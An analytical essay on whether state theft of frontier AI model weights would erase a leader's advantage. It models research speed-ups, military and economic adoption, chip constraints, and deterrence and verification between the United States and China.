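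Banerjee imagined that OpenAI had an internal model that made its AI research five times faster. A thief could use it to speed up its own research by the same factor. In his view, this would make it "dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog". His example leaves out the difference between the two sides' chips, which limit how many copies of the model each side can run and how many experiments those copies can carry out.

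The following calculation adds that difference. It measures progress in ordinary months, where one ordinary month is the progress either side made in a month before it had the model. The thief starts seven ordinary months behind. The leader begins using the model on the day of the theft, and the thief spends a month getting it to work. The last column shows how long before the end of the year the leader reached the level that the thief has at the end of the year.

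| Leader's speed | Follower's speed after the first month | Gap after a year, in ordinary months | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (no theft) | 55 | 11 months |
| 5 | 2 | 44 | 8.8 months |
| 5 | 3 | 33 | 6.6 months |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 2.2 months |
| 1.2 | 1 (no theft) | 9.4 | 7.8 months |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 6 months |

In the third row, for example, the leader makes 60 ordinary months of progress in the year. The thief makes 1 in the first month and 33 in the other 11, which leaves it 33 behind. The leader reached the thief's year-end level after 5.4 months, so the lag is 6.6 months.

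The thief doesn't overtake the leader in any row. Since it has fewer chips, its speed would probably be well below the leader's, as in the second and third rows. At a speed of 3, the theft would still be a large benefit, because it roughly preserves the original lag, which would otherwise have grown to 11 months. The thief would get ahead only if the leader slowed down, for example by stopping to make its models safer or using most of its chips to serve customers.

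A fivefold speed-up also seems well beyond what models provided in 2026. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, but that need not make research several times faster. If writing code took half of researchers' time and AI made it ten times faster, research would go only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for experiments, which use most of a developer's computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from AI in AI research as perhaps "noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years.

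The last two rows of the table, which assume a speed-up of only 20 per cent, may therefore be closer to the situation in 2026. In those rows, after a year, the theft has shortened the lag in the thief's own research by less than two months. The thief could also use the stolen model for about six months, until its own models were better.

The stakes would be higher if AI took over most AI research and progress became much faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites forecasts in which the median length of such a period at full speed is between 9 and 18 months, although the forecasters think it could last many years. A seven-month lag would take up about 40 to 80 per cent of a period of 9 to 18 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a state could use such a period to turn a modest military lead into a decisive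 one, for instance in cyberspace. According to *Against racing to AGI*, it is unclear whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage even then.

A trailing state would have much more reason to steal during a period of accelerated progress, but each stolen model would also go out of date sooner. If the leader made five ordinary months of progress every month, a thief that needed one month to get a model running would be five ordinary months behind by the time it could use it.

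### Armies and companies have to use it

A government gains little power from a model that its armed forces and companies don't use. Horowitz's work on military innovation, discussed earlier, treated cost and the difficulty of reorganising as the main obstacles for armed forces. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, by spreading it through many industries, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in much of science, but the United States was better at spreading machine-based manufacturing across its economy.

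*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on Ding's work with Allan Dafoe to point out that a state may not need the most advanced technology to remain competitive. If adoption takes decades, a seven-month lag hardly matters, and neither does a theft that shortens it to one month.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, expects much faster adoption in military matters, claiming that a government could field a new AI capability, such as better control of drone swarms, in "weeks, not years". Its best evidence for fast adoption is that the makers of the Firefox web browser used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But they already had engineers to fix bugs. An army that wanted to use AI to control drones would have to build the drones, train its units and decide how far to trust the system.

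Both views may be right about different uses. A hacking unit could probably start using a stolen model in weeks because its work resembles what Firefox's engineers did. Adopting one for logistics or battle planning would take longer, but most of that delay occurs only once. An army that has already built a planning system around a domestic model could swap in a stolen one fairly quickly. A state that has already adopted AI widely would therefore gain more from each theft.

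Stolen models are much harder to spread through an economy because a government that gave one to thousands of companies could hardly keep the theft secret. Banerjee thinks exposure would damage the government's diplomatic relations. He also expects the original developer to respond to a public copy by releasing its best model and selling it for less than the thief could. A government would therefore probably keep a stolen model for military, intelligence and research work.

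For the rest of its economy, China can use its own companies' models. Anthropic acknowledges that China could overcome its deficit in model quality by adopting slightly weaker models faster and more effectively than the United States adopts better ones. China would not need to steal weights to do that.

### Whether an AI lead can last

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Claims about whether a lead can survive theft therefore have to rely on judgements about security and incentives.

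Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips, and use that lead to achieve what he called "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up and left the United States without an equal. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

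Amodei has continued to argue that democracies should lead in AI. In a January 2026 essay, he described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to surpass it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

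His company's *2028* paper estimates that the United States was at least several months ahead of China in May 2026, and says that the right policies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, American companies release much better models in 2028, and China does not get similar abilities until 2029 or 2030.

That scenario assumes China does not steal the weights. If it did, and needed one or two months to put a stolen model to use, it could have the same abilities in 2028, and each theft would help for 10 to 23 months. The paper's proposals cover chip smuggling, foreign data centres, chip-making equipment and distillation, but not the theft of weights. Anthropic works to protect its own weights but doesn't claim it can stop the most capable states. There is therefore little evidence that a long lead in models would be secure.

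A lasting lead in computing power is better supported, since nobody can copy chips over a network. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But an "eternal 1991" would require China to remain unable to make enough advanced chips of its own, and Epoch AI thinks China is more likely to catch up in chip production the further ahead one looks.

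Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume the opposite about theft. They consider it implausible that American developers could secure their models against another superpower. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals. They argue that removing these researchers would drive talent abroad, and that moving everyone else to an isolated site would slow the work. They recommend protecting weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and they want the United States to compete with China in chips and drones instead of trying to be the only country with advanced AI.

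The assessment that frontier developers were at about SL3 in 2026 supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view of current security, but it doesn't show that better security is impossible. Anthropic's prototype of an isolated research system suggests that some developers think better security is worth trying. Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to compete in chips fits the evidence better, because power would depend heavily on chips if both sides had similar models.

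*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one state dominance, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It lists stealing model weights, alongside covert sabotage, as a step a rival might take. Sabotage slows the leader down, while theft leaves the leader's project intact and gives the thief a copy. A state that could steal each new model might have less reason to risk an attack, at least while progress was slow enough for its copies to remain useful.

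This choice is central to Katzke and Futerman's case against a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that America's rivals can keep pace if espionage works, but may attack the American project to stop it if espionage fails. They believe stolen weights could let rivals close technological gaps rapidly and "at minimal cost".

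The speed is plausible, but closing the gap would take more than this suggests, because the thief needs chips and has to keep stealing. Under their own assumptions, a rival would also have less reason to feel safe after successful espionage. They argue that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage only if its abilities improved extremely fast. In that case, a rival whose copy was one month old might be too far behind to defend itself. The rival might then consider an attack even if its spies had succeeded, so a race could be more dangerous than their argument implies.

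One proposal is that the United States and China agree to restrain AI development and verify that both comply. Theft would complicate this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of how states might verify restraint in AI, finds that a lead gives the leader time to respond because a follower must first catch up. A follower that stole the leader's newest model could erase most of a seven-month lead in one or two months. The two governments would therefore need to protect model weights as well as monitor each other's chips.
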